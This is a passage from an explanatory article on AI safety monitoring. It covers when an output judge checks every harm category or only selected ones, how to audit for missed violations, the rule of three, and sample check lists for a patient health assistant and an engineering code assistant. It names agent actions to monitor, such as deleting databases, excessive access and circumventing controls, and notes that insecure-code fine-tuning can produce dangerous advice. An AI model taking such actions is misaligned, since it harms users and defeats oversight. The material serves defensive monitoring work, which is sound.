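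It makes sense to start with broad checks and narrow them later. OpenAI often launches a new model with stricter policies and more computation for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. A company could also apply its full list for the first few months, and wait until it has enough data before limiting checks for a mild category to the cases where it is relevant.

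### An audit a company could run

The following procedure estimates how many violations selective review misses because it left out their category:

1. Draw a random sample from all outputs, including those that raised no flags, and save the selective verdicts.
2. Apply the full list to the sample. If the company uses the same judge, it can keep the existing verdicts and run only the omitted categories, each in a separate call to prevent interference.
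3. Find the outputs that the full list flagged and selective review passed.
4. Have people decide which of these flags are correct, without telling them which check raised the flag.
5. Calculate the rate of missed violations and its margin of error.

Suppose the meal-planning company audits 20,000 outputs with the 14-category judge from the example. The full list flags about 1,060 outputs that selective review passed, and people confirm four as violations. If *m* is the number of confirmed violations, *n* the sample size and *d* the sensitivity of the full check, the estimated rate is

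*m* / (*n* × *d*) = 4 / (20,000 × 0.9) ≈ 22 per 100,000 outputs.

With only four confirmed violations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 57 per 100,000. If selective review caught 14 violations in the same sample, it found 78 percent of the 18 known ones, but the true share could be anywhere from about 55 to 91 percent. The audit would show that selective review misses some violations, but would give only a rough estimate of how many.

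The people who settle the differences may make mistakes too. Only one flag in 265 is correct here, and the research on rare targets suggests that tired readers will overlook some of the real violations. A second AI check with the accuracy assumed above would leave them about 57 texts to read, and about one in 14 of them would be a real violation. The second check might also remove a real violation, so people should read a sample of the flags it clears.

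The company also needs an estimate of *d*, because the audit doesn't include violations that the full check misses. To get one, the company can have people write a few hundred replies with hidden violations in unlikely categories and see how many the judge flags. These replies are probably easier to spot than real violations, so this will tend to overestimate *d* and underestimate the number of missed violations. Reading a sample of unflagged outputs also helps, but the sample would have to be very large to find harms this rare.

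### The rule of three

An audit may well find no violations at all. The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible after such a result. If a fraction *p* of outputs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* outputs contains no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for a small *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, or who have yet to see one go disastrously wrong.

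If a company audits 3,000 outputs and finds no harm, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful outputs is below about 0.1 percent. For a service that produces a million outputs a day, that still allows up to 1,000 harmful ones daily. To lower that limit to one a day, the company would have to audit three million outputs and find no harm.

The rule assumes the audit detects every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study's investigators looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. If the full check detects only half of all violations, the limit after 3,000 clean outputs doubles to 0.2 percent, or 2,000 a day. The limit also applies only to the model and the kind of traffic the company sampled, so a new model version requires a new audit.

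The limit is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, warns that the rule can make side effects nobody has observed look more common than they are. A company that has audited only 3,000 outputs can't tell whether it faces 1,000 harmful replies a day or none. It might accept that uncertainty for mild profanity, but it should keep checking for poisonous advice.

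### Two deployments

The right way to combine full and selective checks depends on who uses the product and what its mistakes can do. The table gives one reasonable division for a hospital's assistant that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines, and another for a software company's assistant that writes code and runs commands for its own engineers.

| | Health assistant for patients | Code assistant for engineers |
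|---|---|---|
| Always on | Self-harm, dangerous medical advice, toxic substances, violence, weapons, child sexual exploitation, other patients' data | Destructive commands, exposed passwords, access beyond the task, disabled security controls, malicious code, an umbrella category for severe harm to people |
| Chosen by topic | Eating disorders in adults, financial and legal advice, copyright, defamation | Flaws in code for logins or payments, customers' personal data, software licenses, medical and legal advice |
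| Left out | A general ban on sexual topics | A general ban on discussing cyberattacks |

The health assistant needs the longer list of harms to people because patients may act on a reply immediately and often can't tell whether it is wrong. The self-harm check has to stay on even when the question seems purely medical, because someone planning an overdose may ask only about the maximum dose of a painkiller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests based on conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. The judge should therefore read the whole conversation, not just the latest reply.

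The hospital should also adjust the list for patients' ages. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18 in areas such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods, so the hospital could always check the eating disorder category for younger patients. Like the health forum discussed earlier, it should leave out a general ban on sexual topics.

False flags can be dangerous here too, because a blocked reply might have told a patient to go to an emergency room. The hospital should give flagged replies a closer second check and send unresolved cases to a nurse instead of refusing to answer. The medical advice policy should also include specific questions about omissions, such as whether the reply tells a patient with chest pain to seek urgent help.

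The code assistant can do most of its damage through actions. Deleting a customer database may be irreversible, so the judge must check the command before it runs, even if the engineer asked for something routine. OpenAI's system card lists data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls as examples of harmful agent actions. In its public products, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for such behavior, even though this takes significant computation.

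Checks on the code can be more selective because engineers can test it and colleagues can review it before customers use it. The judge can look for flaws in login code in the background while the engineer keeps working. The company's security team needs to discuss cyberattacks to prevent them, so a general ban on the subject would cause many pointless interruptions.

The experiments on insecure code show that training a model on a narrow coding task can make it give dangerous advice about other things, so self-harm and violence may be relevant even to a code assistant. An umbrella category covers such replies with one extra verdict. If the company later fine-tunes the assistant on its own code, it should run a new full audit before relying on the old results.
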